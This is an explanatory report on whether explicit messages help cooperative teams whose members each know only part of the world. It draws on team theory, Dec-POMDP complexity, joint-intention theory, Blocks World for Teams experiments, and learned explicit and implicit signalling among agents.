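# Does Explicit Communication Improve Cooperative Teams When No Member Knows the Whole World?

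## What the question means and how it is tested

A cooperative team is a group whose members all want the same outcome. Often no member knows enough to bring it about alone. For example, four people might be searching an office building for coloured boxes that they have to carry to the front door. Each has looked into two or three rooms. Together they may already know where every box is, but no one knows all the locations, and the person about to open room 7 doesn't know that a colleague emptied it five minutes ago. They could radio each other, or they could keep quiet and rely on habit and on what they notice of each other's movements.

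The searchers have *incomplete information*, meaning that each team member knows only part of the state of the world that bears on the task. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) list communication among the capabilities that cooperation requires. They distinguish problems of pure common interest from mixed-motive problems, where trust and deception matter. The search is a problem of pure common interest, so nobody has a reason to lie about room 7. If the radio fails to help, the explanation must be something other than dishonesty. Perhaps the message came too late, the others already knew, or reading it took longer than opening the door.

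An experiment can test whether messages help only if it specifies the task, the measure, and the silent team used for comparison. Suppose the team with radios finishes in 45 minutes. The same messages halve the time compared with a silent team that wanders at random and needs 90 minutes, but cut it by only a tenth compared with a silent team that split up the floors beforehand and needs 50.

There are roughly three views on this question. The first is that a team should communicate freely, so that nobody has to rediscover what a teammate already knows. The second is that it should coordinate silently, because good conventions and attentive teammates make most messages unnecessary. The third is that a member should speak only when the message is useful enough to justify the time, bandwidth, attention or computation it takes. Some of the apparent disagreement is about terminology, because researchers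 do not agree on what counts as silence.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

In robotics, Balch and Arkin (1994), in *Communication in Reactive Multiagent Robotic Systems*, classed communication as explicit when it is a deliberate act. A robot that switches on a lamp to show that it has found something communicates explicitly, even if the lamp carries a single bit. If a second robot works out whether the first has found anything by watching it move (apparently random wandering suggests that it hasn't), the communication is implicit. Traces in the environment are also implicit communication. In the paper's grazing task, which is much like mowing a lawn, robots can see which ground their teammates have covered.

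Psychologists who study human teams have mostly focused on a different distinction, between explicit and implicit coordination. Serfaty and Kleinman (1990), in *Adaption processes in team decisionmaking and coordination*, used "explicit coordination" for passing on information and resources in response to requests, and for messages that coordinate actions. Implicit coordination relied on predicting what teammates would need. Entin and Serfaty (1999) defined explicit coordination more narrowly, as only "the transfer of information and resources in response to requests". Anything that "relies on anticipation of the information and resource needs of the other team members" is implicit.

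Under that wording, a searcher who calls out unasked that room 7 is empty is coordinating implicitly. *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu et al., 2016) adopted Entin and Serfaty's definition and coded the messages of human teams accordingly. It coded "Where are you?" and an order to pick up a red block as explicit, but "Room A2 contains a yellow block" as implicit, even though a player had to choose that message from a menu and press send.

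Both usages can appear in the same text. Rico, Sánchez-Manzanares and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination Processes in Work Teams*, define implicit coordination as acting together without the need for direct communication. Yet the first behaviour they list as characteristic of it is giving teammates relevant information that they have not asked for. Their worked example fits the definition better than the list does. Without anyone speaking, a firefighter preparing the hoses estimates how much length the colleagues nearest the fire will need, and places the couplings where they won't snag on the stairs.

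This report uses Balch and Arkin's distinction because its question is about talking versus silence. *Explicit communication* means any deliberate message from one team member to another, whether requested or volunteered. *Implicit coordination* means fitting one's actions to those of teammates without messages, by convention, observation or inference. Entin and Serfaty's distinction, between requested and volunteered messages, is useful for some purposes. A request and its answer make two messages where a volunteered fact makes one, and the "anticipation ratio" in that literature measures which a team relies on.

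A finding that "implicit coordination" works better can mean that teams did better when members volunteered messages. Such a finding may therefore be evidence for communication rather than for silence.

### Findings and intentions

Messages also differ in content. A *belief message* is about the state of the world ("room B4 contains a red block"), and an *intention message* is about what the sender is going to do ("I am going to room B4"). *The Role of Communication in Coordination Protocols for Cooperative Robot Teams* (Wei, Hindriks and Jonker, 2014) calls these beliefs and goals. *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks* (Singh, Sonenberg and Miller, 2016) calls them world knowledge and intentions. Both kinds add to the team's *shared mental model*, the overlap in what members believe about the task, the world and each other, which some researchers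 quantify as *sharedness*.

A belief message about what is in B4 lets a robot skip searching that room. A goal message that a teammate is on the way to B4 lets the robot go somewhere else before the two meet at the door. Wei and colleagues point out that the messages also differ in timing, since a belief message describes what is already true and a goal message describes what a robot plans to do in the near future.

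Some messages are hard to classify as beliefs or intentions. Singh and colleagues count "I have delivered the red block" as an intention because it implies that the sender has finished with one goal and may be about to adopt another, although it literally reports a past event. Butchibabu and colleagues instead divide messages into "deliberative" and "reactive". They describe deliberative messages as conveying information related to goals, which sounds like intentions, but they code a message as deliberative if it bears on the next blocks the team has to deliver. "Room A2 contains a yellow block" therefore qualifies, though it is a belief message in the terms used here. Before comparing "goal" messages across studies, it helps to check which messages each study includes.

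### Blocks World for Teams

Much of the evidence comes from a single simulated building, Blocks World for Teams (BW4T), which Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2009. In this *search-and-retrieve task*, a team must find objects at unknown places and bring them to a base. The software's page, *Blocks World for Teams*, describes games for teams of people, artificial agents, or both.

The building consists of rooms joined by corridors. Coloured blocks lie scattered in the rooms, and one room, called the drop zone, is the base. The team has a list of the colours it must deliver. An agent walks to a room, looks at what is there, picks up a block of the right colour, carries it to the drop zone and puts it down. It can carry one block at a time. In the version that Wei and colleagues used, each room, including the drop zone, holds only one robot at a time, so a second robot has to wait or go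 elsewhere. Robots can pass through each other in the corridors, so they block each other only at doors.

Deliveries can be unordered or ordered. Wei and colleagues had their robots bring back ten blocks out of thirty. In the unordered task, all ten were the same colour, so the robots could deliver them in any order. In the ordered task, the team had to follow a random sequence of colours. A robot in the ordered task can therefore arrive with a useful block too early, which can't happen in the unordered one. It then has to wait outside the drop zone until the team needs that colour, or put the block down in a nearby room and come back for it.

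Each of these robots starts with a map of the rooms, the full list of required colours and the names of its teammates. It learns which blocks are in a room only by entering it. It cannot see its teammates, but it learns that a room is occupied when it tries to enter and fails.

Versions of the task also differ in how much teammates have left to tell each other. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the simulator informs every robot of the next colour whenever a robot puts down the block that the team currently needs, so even a silent team can follow its own progress. The human players whom Butchibabu and colleagues studied could see the blocks in the drop zone only while standing in it, so they had to walk there to check or wait for someone to tell them. The message "I just dropped off a yellow block" is therefore informative to these players, but would tell the robots very little. The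 players could, however, see without being told whether an adjacent room was occupied, because its door was red if somebody was inside and green if not.

Wei and colleagues chose their silent team carefully, which made the comparison much fairer than one against robots that wander at random. They identified four decisions that a robot without messages must make: which room to try first, whether to use the discovery that a room is occupied, which room to try next, and what to do with a block that the team will need only later. Each decision had two options. They discarded the plainly bad combinations, ran the rest, and used the one with the best average time as the baseline for the talking teams.

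It is still not the best silent team imaginable. All the silent robots go after the same currently needed block, and none of the combinations assigns each robot its own rooms in advance, which would require no messages during the search. The talking robots follow rules for dividing up rooms and blocks, so some of their advantage could come from having a division of labour at all. Those rules depend on information from messages, so the silent team can't use them. The closest substitute would be a fixed division agreed beforehand.

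### What the experiments measure

The main measure is *completion time*, the time the team takes to deliver everything on the list. Wei and colleagues add three others that help to explain it:

- *Interference* is members getting in each other's way. They count every attempt by a robot to enter a room that another robot occupies.
- *Duplicated effort* is work that adds nothing because a teammate has done it or is doing it. They count the blocks that robots drop without contributing to the team's goal.
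- The *number of messages* is a rough stand-in for communication cost, with separate counts for beliefs and goals.

None of these measures is quite what its name suggests. The count of duplicated effort includes wasted blocks but not wasted visits, so a robot that searches a room its teammate searched a minute earlier adds nothing to the total. Low interference isn't necessarily a success, because robots that know a lot about each other's whereabouts may walk farther as they keep changing course or choose more distant rooms to stay out of the way.

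Completion time needs the most care, because it may or may not include the cost of talking. Balch and Arkin also chose time as their main measure, but they considered money, energy and reliability as alternatives, and made no claim that time was the best. They also showed how to combine two measures in one. If each robot costs as much as 300 time steps, a team of $N$ robots that finishes in time $T$ scores $300N + T$, and lower is better. The same trick works for messages:

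$$J = T + cM$$

Here $M$ is the number of messages and $c$ is the amount of time each message counts as. Judging a team by completion time alone sets $c$ to zero. This is a substantive assumption for the robots of Wei and colleagues, because their messages always reach every teammate and are not counted in the comparison of times. With people, $T$ already includes some of the time spent communicating. Players in the study by Butchibabu and colleagues assembled each message from drop-down menus, and they were not directing the robot while they did so. Two experiments can therefore both report completion time but differ in whether communicating added to it.

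### How closely the work is tied together

*Interdependence* is the degree to which one member's progress depends on what the others do. Saavedra, Earley and Van Dyne (1993), in *Complex Interdependence in Task-Performing Groups*, used four grades of it to study human groups. Singh and colleagues adopted the same four grades and built BW4T tasks for all but the lowest, which they judged too simple to be worth studying.

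| Grade | How the work fits together | Everyday example | Version in BW4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Members can finish their parts without any interaction | Fruit pickers filling separate baskets | No version in the experiments of Singh and colleagues; agents with separate rooms and separate lists would fit |
| Sequential | One member's part comes after another's | A relay race | One agent delivers the first three blocks on the list, another the last three |
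| Reciprocal | Members take turns, each doing part of the task | A surgical team | Two sets of colours alternate on the list, and each agent can lift only one set |
| Team | Members work at the same time, sometimes on one joint action | Two people lifting a heavy object | Any order of delivery will do, but some blocks are too heavy for one agent to lift |

Singh and colleagues rank the grades by how much agents depend on each other and need to coordinate. The team task, the top grade in BW4T, is a bit odd because it adds heavy blocks to the reciprocal task but also reduces dependence by dropping the fixed order and letting every agent lift every colour. Any of these three changes could explain a difference between the two tasks in the value of messages. "Ordered" and "highly interdependent" are also separate properties, since the team task has no order at all.

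Labels from other studies don't correspond exactly to the levels of the ladder. Butchibabu and colleagues grade their tasks by complexity. In the low-complexity task, a team fetches six blue blocks. In the medium-complexity task, it fetches sixteen blocks in two alternating sequences, and each player may deliver only one colour. In the high-complexity task, it fetches six blocks in five colours in a fixed sequence, and anyone may deliver any block. By the definitions in the table, the medium task is the reciprocal one, because the player with pink can't deliver until the player with green has, and vice versa. In the high-complexity task, one player could in principle fetch all six blocks alone. The study's findings about "complex" tasks are therefore about sequences of many colours, and are little evidence of how much the players depended on each other.

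## Why pooling information should help a team

The case for communicating freely rests on an argument that needs no experiment:

1. All members want the same outcome.
2. A message adds to what its receiver can base a decision on. A searcher who knows whether room 7 is empty can do one thing if it is and another if it isn't.
3. An ideal team can always ignore a message and do whatever it would have done in silence.
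4. So free information never lowers the best result the team can achieve.

The conclusion is weaker than "communication helps". A message may add nothing, and the conclusion concerns only the best achievable result, which may be far better than what a given team achieves.

### Team theory

The argument comes from economics. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), Jacob Marschak set out to study organisations scientifically, starting with a particularly simple kind. His later book with Roy Radner, *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), became the standard statement of the theory. According to *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), Marschak and Radner define a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests. *Incentives in Teams* describes the members' task as choosing rules for what they observe, what they tell each other and how they act on what they know.

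A rule here is a complete plan: for everything a member might learn, it specifies what the member will do. Let $s$ be the state of the world, $y_i$ what member $i$ learns about it, and $\alpha_i$ the rule that turns $y_i$ into an action. If everybody shares the payoff $u$, the best the team can do on average is

$$V = \max_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n} \mathbb{E}\big[u(s, \alpha_1(y_1), \dots, \alpha_n(y_n))\big]$$

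If a message $m$ reaches member 1, who then knows both $y_1$ and $m$, every old rule is still available because member 1 can ignore $m$. The team therefore chooses from all the old rules plus some new ones, and the best rule in this larger set can't be worse than the best of the old ones.

Suppose a building has four rooms, with one in the east wing and one in the west wing on each of two floors. A box too heavy for one person is equally likely to be in any of them. Ana knows which floor it is on, and Ben knows which wing it is in. Each has time to visit one room. The team earns 10 if both go to the right room and nothing otherwise.

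| What Ana and Ben do | Chance that both reach the box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each guesses the missing half | 1/4 | 2.5 |
| They follow a convention: upper goes with east, lower with west | 1/2 | 5 |
| Ana tells Ben the floor, and Ben doesn't reply | 1/2 | 5 |
| Each tells the other | 1 | 10 |

The convention works whenever the box is in the upper east or lower west room. No silent plan does better. Ana can choose only one wing for each floor, so the pair can succeed for at most two of the four rooms.

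Exchanging messages therefore gains the pair 7.5 over guessing and 5 over a good convention. Ana's message alone gains nothing over the convention, because Ben learns exactly where the box is but can't lift it alone, and Ana still has to guess the wing. So the value of a message can depend on whether another message follows it.

The proof also does not cover teams that have settled on poor rules. *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) likewise compares ways of distributing information by the highest payoff each allows.

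### Why the shared goal matters

The first premise seems minor, but the argument fails without it. Suppose two neighbours would each like to insure the other against fire, and both know that exactly one of their houses will burn. If they learn which one before they sign, the neighbour whose house is safe will refuse, and they will lose the insurance they both wanted. Neither can prevent this by ignoring the news, because the other will still react to it.

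According to *Continuity Properties of Value Functions in Information Structures* (2021), more information can't hurt in team problems, but in games generally it can help or hurt the player who receives it. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) gives an example with two competing teams in which more information raises each team's expected cost from 1/6 to 2.

The argument does not require identical payoffs. *Positive value of information in games* describes a wider class of situations in which everybody gains from more information. Roughly, one outcome must be best for all the players at once, so that nobody has to give anything up for someone else. A team always meets this condition because its members have identical payoffs.

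### The same argument over many steps

Ana and Ben make one move each. A real search takes many, and what a searcher sees next depends on what everyone did before. The standard model for this is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or *Dec-POMDP*, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman introduced in 2000. It consists of:

- a set $S$ of states, such as all possible positions of the blocks and robots;
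- a set $A_i$ of actions for each member $i$, where $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is the joint action;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, which depend only on the current state and the joint action (this is the "Markov" part);
- a set $\Omega_i$ of observations for each member, and probabilities $O(\omega \mid s, a)$ for the joint observation $\omega$ that follows joint action $a$ and arrival in state $s$;
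- one reward $R(s, a)$, which all members share.

A member's *policy* maps the history of its own observations to an action. The goal is to find the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps. If the reward is $-1$ for every step until the last delivery, this means finishing as soon as possible on average.

A Dec-POMDP has no separate channel for messages. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) added one. At each step in this model, members observe and send messages, then update their beliefs and act. The reward has one part for actions and another for messages. The message part is never positive, so a message can increase the team's total reward only through what its receivers do afterwards.

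Pynadath and Tambe prove that if messages are free and can carry a member's whole observation, no policy, including silence or lying, beats telling everyone everything at every step. Their proof elaborates on the "ignore it" premise. Members who know everything can work out what each of them would have said and then believed under any other communication policy, and act as they would have acted under it. The fully informed team can therefore imitate any less informed one.

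Once every member knows everything that any member has observed, the team is equivalent to a single agent that controls every member's actions. Its problem becomes an ordinary POMDP, the single-agent version of the model.

### Why one agent's problem is easier

Pooling information changes the difficulty of planning even though it increases the number of possible plans. For example, two members might each have two possible observations and two actions at each of three steps. If they don't communicate, each member can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different histories and so has $2^{14}$ = 16,384 policies, which gives the pair about 268 million combinations. If they pool everything, each step has four joint observations and four joint actions, which makes 84 histories and $4^{84}$ policies, a number with 51 digits.

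The pooled problem is still easier in the worst case, because a planner can work backwards from the last step, choosing the best joint action for each history separately. This doesn't work for a silent team. Ana's best action depends on what Ben is about to do, which depends on what Ben has seen, which Ana doesn't know. The planner has to choose actions for all of Ana's and Ben's possible histories together.

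Pynadath and Tambe classify how hard it is to decide whether a team can reach a given total reward. Their classes, from easiest to hardest, are P, NP, PSPACE and NEXP. An algorithm can solve problems in P in time that grows only polynomially with their size. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Problems in PSPACE need only polynomial memory but may take very long to solve. For problems in NEXP, just writing down a proposed solution can take exponential time. Each entry in the table means that the problem is among the hardest in that class.

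| What members observe at each step | No messages, or messages at any price | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each member sees the whole state | P | P |
| The members' observations together reveal the whole state | NEXP | P |
| Even together, the observations leave something hidden | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP |

Communication makes no difference in the top row, where every member already knows the state of the world, or in the bottom row, where no member has anything to tell. BW4T belongs in the third row because even robots that pool all their information don't know what is in a room that none of them has opened.

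No communication and communication with a penalty share a column because the general problem includes penalties so high that no member would ever send a message. The right-hand column applies if the penalty is low enough that telling everything is still the best policy.

These classes describe how hard planning is in the worst case, not how well the team performs. As Pynadath and Tambe note, removing all of a team's sensors moves its planning problem from NEXP down to NP, but nobody would expect the team to perform better. Even a problem in P can be impractical to solve, because the time grows with the number of states. Ten distinguishable blocks in nine rooms can be arranged in about 3.5 billion ways, before counting the robots' positions. The robots of Wei and colleagues follow simple rules instead of planning this way, so the drop from NEXP to PSPACE doesn't directly help them.

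### What members owe each other

Another argument for communicating starts from what it means to act together. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, distinguish a convoy, which is a team, from ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by signs and rules of the road without being one. Their account of the difference is called *joint-intention theory*, and *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) formalizes it in logic.

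In their example, A is driving ahead to show B the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this, but that isn't enough. If A realises that she doesn't know where B lives, she has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. Likewise, if B recognises the neighbourhood, he can pull over to enjoy the view.

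Things can go wrong even if neither ever happens. If B stops because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

The remedy is a *joint persistent goal*. Two agents have one if they mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved and that both want it achieved. (A belief is mutual if both hold it, both believe that both hold it, and so on.) They must also stay bound to it in a particular way until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. Until then each agent must be in one of three conditions:

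- it does not believe that the goal is achieved, and wants to achieve it;
- it believes that the goal is achieved, and wants this to become mutual belief;
- it believes that the goal is impossible, and wants this to become mutual belief.

The definition implies a duty to tell the others. Suppose one searcher discovers that the last box on the list was destroyed a week ago. The others don't know yet, so the joint commitment still binds her and she must meet one of the three conditions. She can't meet the first, because she can no longer want to fetch the box, or the second, because she doesn't believe that anyone has delivered it. That leaves the third, so her commitment to fetching the box becomes a commitment to making its loss known. Levesque and colleagues prove this for both impossible and achieved goals, provided that the agent doesn't change its mind about the discovery.

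This also explains why it can be reasonable for a searcher to keep working without checking on the others. He can count on them to tell him if he is wasting his time.

The duty covers only the status of a joint goal, so a member must report the contents of room 7 only if they settle that status. The theorems do not show that a team with this duty finishes sooner. Pynadath and Tambe object that the theory ignores the resources needed to reach mutual belief, which they consider valuable only if it improves the team's performance. They add that the theory is unnecessary where messages use no resources, because members can tell each other everything.

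### Letting agents learn what to tell

Neither argument shows what the messages should look like. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents adjust their behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward, have tried letting the agents work this out.

Later work followed the pattern of two systems from 2016. In DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), by Foerster, Assael, de Freitas and Whiteson, messages are continuous numbers during training, so the algorithm can calculate how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's error and correct the sender. After training, the agents send discrete signals. In CommNet, by Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, each agent broadcasts a list of numbers from inside its neural network and receives the average of what the others broadcast. The average stays the same size however many agents there are, but the receiver can't tell from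 it who sent what.

Later systems became more selective about what to send, when and to whom. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these systems still don't directly address whether the receivers can reconstruct the hidden state. Their method, LMAC, is designed to make that possible. A language model takes a description of the task and writes a program that turns the agents' observations into messages. Using 5,000 recorded runs, a separate neural network then tries to reconstruct the full state from one agent's observations and the messages it receives. The language model gets a list of the facts the agents can't recover and adds to the messages. In a second revision, it adds information to help all agents recover facts that only some could recover before. The agents then learn to play with the finished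 program, without calling the language model again.

In one of the test tasks, from the computer game StarCraft II, ten units have to converge on an enemy that only a scout can see. In the first version of the program, the scout sends the enemy's position relative to itself, which the other units can't use unless they know where the scout is. The first revision adds clues to the scout's own position. The second adds a fixed reference point and names for the teammates in view, because some units still couldn't tell who they were looking at.

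As expected from the theory, teams in these experiments won more often when their messages improved. Across four StarCraft tasks that depend heavily on communication, the average win rate rose from 68.5% with the first version to 77.8% with the first revision and 82.9% with the second. The last figure is close to the win rate of agents that are given the whole state.

Another set of StarCraft tasks, which randomises the units and their positions in every game, gave a stranger result. The team that doesn't communicate uses QMIX, the learning algorithm that LMAC builds on.

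| Win rate in % | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages (QMIX) | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| Every agent receives the others' observations (FullComm) | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| Every agent receives the whole state (QMIX+State) | 64.8 | 56.4 | 40.1 |
| Designed messages (LMAC) | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |

FullComm is the closest thing in the experiment to the policy that Pynadath and Tambe proved unbeatable, yet it does far worse than the silent team. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because FullComm's agents could in principle learn to ignore the extra input and play like the silent team, but they didn't do so within the three million steps of training. In another StarCraft task, FullComm made errors in reconstructing an enemy's position, which Bae and colleagues attribute to redundant information.

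LMAC also scores slightly above the agents that receive the whole state, which couldn't happen if those agents used the state ideally. The margins are only 1.6 to 3.1 points, about as large as the variation between training runs, so they may be due to chance, but the collapse of FullComm is much too large to explain that way.

The messages can't explain all of LMAC's 6 to 10 point lead over teams that don't communicate, because LMAC also trains its agents to compress what they receive and to judge which parts of the state they know reliably. On the communication-heavy tasks, removing a component that discourages redundant content cut the win rate from 82.9% to 66.5%, even though the message program stayed the same. Going back to the first, crude version of the messages lowered the win rate by less.

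### What the theorem assumes

Someone who thinks that teams should talk less can accept the proof and reject one of its assumptions:

- *Messages cost nothing.* If each message costs Ana and Ben $c$, talking earns them $10 - 2c$ and the convention earns 5, so they should keep quiet once $c$ exceeds 2.5. Pynadath and Tambe themselves went on to test communication policies on a simulated helicopter team.
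- *Nothing gets lost.* In their model every message arrives instantly and intact, and everybody knows that it does. Levesque and colleagues similarly assume that mutual belief is always attainable. Over an unreliable radio, Ana needs Ben to confirm that he heard her, Ben needs to know that his confirmation arrived, and so on without end.
- *Senders are truthful.* Teammates with no reason to lie can still be mistaken. A searcher who misreads a door number sincerely reports the wrong room as empty. An ideal receiver allows for such errors, while a trusting one walks past the box.
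- *Receivers use information ideally.* They remember everything, know each other's policies, and can work out the best response to all of it. The FullComm agents fell well short of this, and language-model agents can also fail to use what their teammates tell them.

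## How teams coordinate without messages

Free messages never lower the best result a team can achieve, and someone who favours silence can accept this because information can also reach teammates in other ways. Before they start, members can agree on much of what they would otherwise need to say. They can infer much of the rest from each other's behaviour. Both methods still work when messages can't get through.

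### Agreeing beforehand

The simplest substitute for a message is a *convention*, a way of acting that everyone follows because they expect the others to follow it. A convention can form without an agreement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. Schelling called such options *focal points* because they stand out to both parties, and both know it. His respondents were in New Haven, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central, so their answer depended on their shared background.

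A team that can meet beforehand can assign roles or divide up the building instead of relying on focal points. One member might search while another carries, for example. Suppose a box is equally likely to be in any of six rooms, and each room takes a minute to search. Two searchers who each pick their own random order find it after 2.5 minutes on average. If each takes three rooms, the average falls to 2. Reporting every searched room by radio couldn't improve on this, because two people can't search more than two new rooms a minute.

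A fixed division is less efficient when the work turns out to be uneven. If Ben's three rooms are cluttered and take three minutes each, he needs nine minutes, while Ana is done after three. A second convention, that whoever finishes early starts on the other's list from the far end, mostly solves this. Ana then searches Ben's last room while he is in his second, and the pair have covered the building after six minutes. But they still don't know that they have finished, so Ben goes on to search his last room even though Ana has already searched it. If Ana finds the box early, he also keeps looking for it.

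### Reading a teammate's actions

Conventions only cover what the team can foresee. In other situations, members can coordinate by watching each other. When Ana knew the floor of the heavy box and Ben knew the wing, they earned 10 by talking and 5 by convention. But they had to choose their rooms without seeing each other move. If they walk together, Ben can follow Ana to the right floor and Ana can then follow Ben into the right wing, so they earn 10 without talking.

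This works because Ben knows Ana's policy. If she would have stayed downstairs had the box been there, her climbing the stairs rules that out. Policies are rarely so clear-cut, and then an action only shifts the probabilities. Let $o$ be what Ana has observed, $a$ what she does, and $\pi(a \mid o)$ the probability that she does it after observing $o$. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(o \mid a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid o)\,P(o)}{\sum_{o'} \pi(a \mid o')\,P(o')}$$

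Suppose Ben thinks there is a 30% chance that room 7 contains a box. Ana looks through its glass door while he watches from down the corridor. He knows that she enters 90% of the time if she sees a box and 20% of the time if she doesn't. If she walks past, the probability of a box falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.03}{0.59} \approx 5\%$$

If she goes in, it rises to 0.27/0.41, or about 66%. Ben learns nearly as much from her behaviour as he would have from the message "room 7 is empty", and she would have behaved that way anyway.

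A newcomer who replaces Ana might prefer to survey the whole floor before picking anything up, and so walk past 90% of rooms whether or not they contain a box. The correct probability of a box would then stay at 30%, but Ben, assuming that everyone works like Ana, would still conclude 5% and skip a room he should have checked.

Even familiar partners have difficulty if both try to infer what the other has seen at the same time. Ana's move then depends on what she has inferred from Ben's, which depends on what he inferred from hers, and so on. Losey, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from My Partner's Actions*, avoided this circularity by giving two robots separate roles. The *speaker* acts only on what it sees for itself. The *listener* assumes that its partner is doing this, and infers from the partner's action what the partner must have seen. The robots then swap roles, because a robot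 that is always the speaker never learns from its partner.

### Carrying a table

In one simulation, two robots carried a table across a plane with obstacles, and each robot could see only half of the obstacles. When one robot swerved for no reason the other could see, the other inferred an obstacle and estimated its position. Teams that could send messages instead sent the exact position and shape of the nearest obstacle.

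Losey and colleagues also proved that robots that swap the roles of speaker and listener can match a team with full information if one action can convey everything a robot sees and the swaps are fast enough. While speaking, a robot makes the push that reveals its obstacle, even if it isn't the best push. While listening, it compensates for the difference. If the best push is 5 units to the left and the revealing push was 3, it pushes 7 next, so the two pushes average 5.

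The table shows how often teams reached the goal without a collision in 1,000 random layouts, with very slight noise in both the messages and the robots' readings of each other's actions.

| Success rate in % | 2 obstacles | 4 obstacles | 8 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages at every step | 99.7 | 98.4 | 90.4 |
| Roles swap every step | 98.9 | 94.3 | 73.8 |
| Roles swap every 4 steps | 89.0 | 77.8 | 53.1 |
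| Roles swap every 16 steps | 81.8 | 65.3 | 38.8 |
| One always speaks, one always listens | 88.9 | 73.1 | 49.5 |
| Neither learns from the other | 75.8 | 55.8 | 29.6 |

Losey and colleagues conclude that teams with roles approach the performance of teams that exchange messages. This holds with two obstacles, where swapping roles quickly achieves 97% of the improvement that messages bring over two robots that learn nothing from each other. With eight obstacles it achieves 73%, leaving a gap of 17 points between teams that swap roles and teams that exchange messages. More noise narrowed this gap to 4 points, but mainly because messages became much less useful and the success rate of the team exchanging them fell to 55%.

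How often robots communicate matters at least as much as whether they use messages. When talking and silent teams communicated equally often, the talking teams always did better, though usually not by much. The two performed almost identically in a version without noise where the robots knew the obstacles' shape. In that version, with eight obstacles, silent robots succeeded 92% of the time when they exchanged information at every step, but only 43% of the time when they did so every 16 steps. A robot that feels its partner's every push can therefore do better than one that gets an occasional perfect message.

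The same team tested roles on two real robot arms that had to put a rod down on a table between two obstacles. Each arm could see only one obstacle. The arms succeeded only when they swapped roles, which they did every half second. But carrying is unusually well suited to coordination without messages, because each robot can sense what the other does to the shared object. The BW4T robots of Wei and colleagues can't see each other, so they have hardly any actions to interpret.

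### Learning to signal through actions

A speaker in the table task informs its partner as a by-product, but agents can also learn to choose actions because they are informative. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2020) calls its method for this policy belief learning. The method alternates between training two networks. One predicts the partner's private information from the partner's past actions, and the other chooses the agent's own actions. In addition to the task reward, an agent earns a bonus when its action brings the partner's belief closer to the truth than it has been so far. For instance, if the partner's probability for the true state rises from 25% to 50%, the bonus is proportional to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

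In one test, a guide knew which of three landmarks a listener should go to but could communicate only by moving. With the bonus, the guide learned to walk to the landmark and the listener learned to follow. Without it, the listener learned to ignore the guide and go to the middle of the three, the sensible position when it doesn't know which landmark is the right one. In a simplified version of bridge bidding, agents with the bonus also bid better than agents without it.

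Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, dropped the inference and used a code. They picked out actions that barely affect the task itself, such as giving a hint in a card game, and assigned each a message that all agents know how to decode. The agents then learned when to send something and what to send. Three games tested the method:

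- In *Guessing Numbers*, three agents each have a digit that only the others can see. A hint shows whether one of the seven segments of somebody's digit, drawn as on a pocket calculator, is lit. Agents using the code needed 8.6 turns on average to finish, against 12.4 for ordinary learning agents. Three of those turns are the final guesses, so the code cut the number of hints from about 9.4 to 5.6.
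- In *Revealing Goals*, four agents on a grid look for targets that only their teammates can see. The code gave them 2.17 times the score of the ordinary agents.
- In *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own, the best version scored 24.91 out of 25. The best earlier learning method scored 23.81, a method based on inferring what teammates know scored 19.13, and average human players score about 17. The 24.91 comes from the best of several training runs. A search-based program is still slightly ahead at 24.96.

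The best Hanabi version used a trick from puzzles about guessing the colour of one's own hat, which lets one signal give two people different information. Suppose Ben's digit is 7 and Carla's is 5. Ana adds them and signals the last digit of the sum, 2. Ben sees Carla's 5 and works out that his own digit must be 7, and Carla works out hers the same way. With this trick, two hints would be enough to finish Guessing Numbers, since each player has 14 possible hints to choose from and needs only ten of them to encode a digit. The learned code, at 5.6, was far from the best possible.

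Whether this counts as silence is debatable, because under Balch and Arkin's distinction a coded hint is explicit communication, like their robot's lamp. The agents of Wang and colleagues even make a separate decision to "send information". The agents' scores show that a team can do without a dedicated channel, but they are still evidence for the value of messages. The table-carrying speaker, which avoids the obstacles it sees, is a much better example of implicit coordination.

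Codes are even more likely to fail with an unfamiliar partner than Ben's reading of Ana was. In one version of the method, messages are initially assigned to hints at random. Two such codes for the same 14 hints, drawn independently, agree on only one hint on average, so an agent from one team would misread nearly every signal from another team's agent. Tian and colleagues also leave open how well their agents would cope with partners whose beliefs work differently. A plain-language message has less of this problem because the newcomer already knows its conventions.

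### Training with messages, acting without them

Another approach lets agents communicate while they learn, then takes the messages away. In one method, TACO, explicit messages guide the agents at first and are gradually removed, so that by the end of training the agents cooperate without them.

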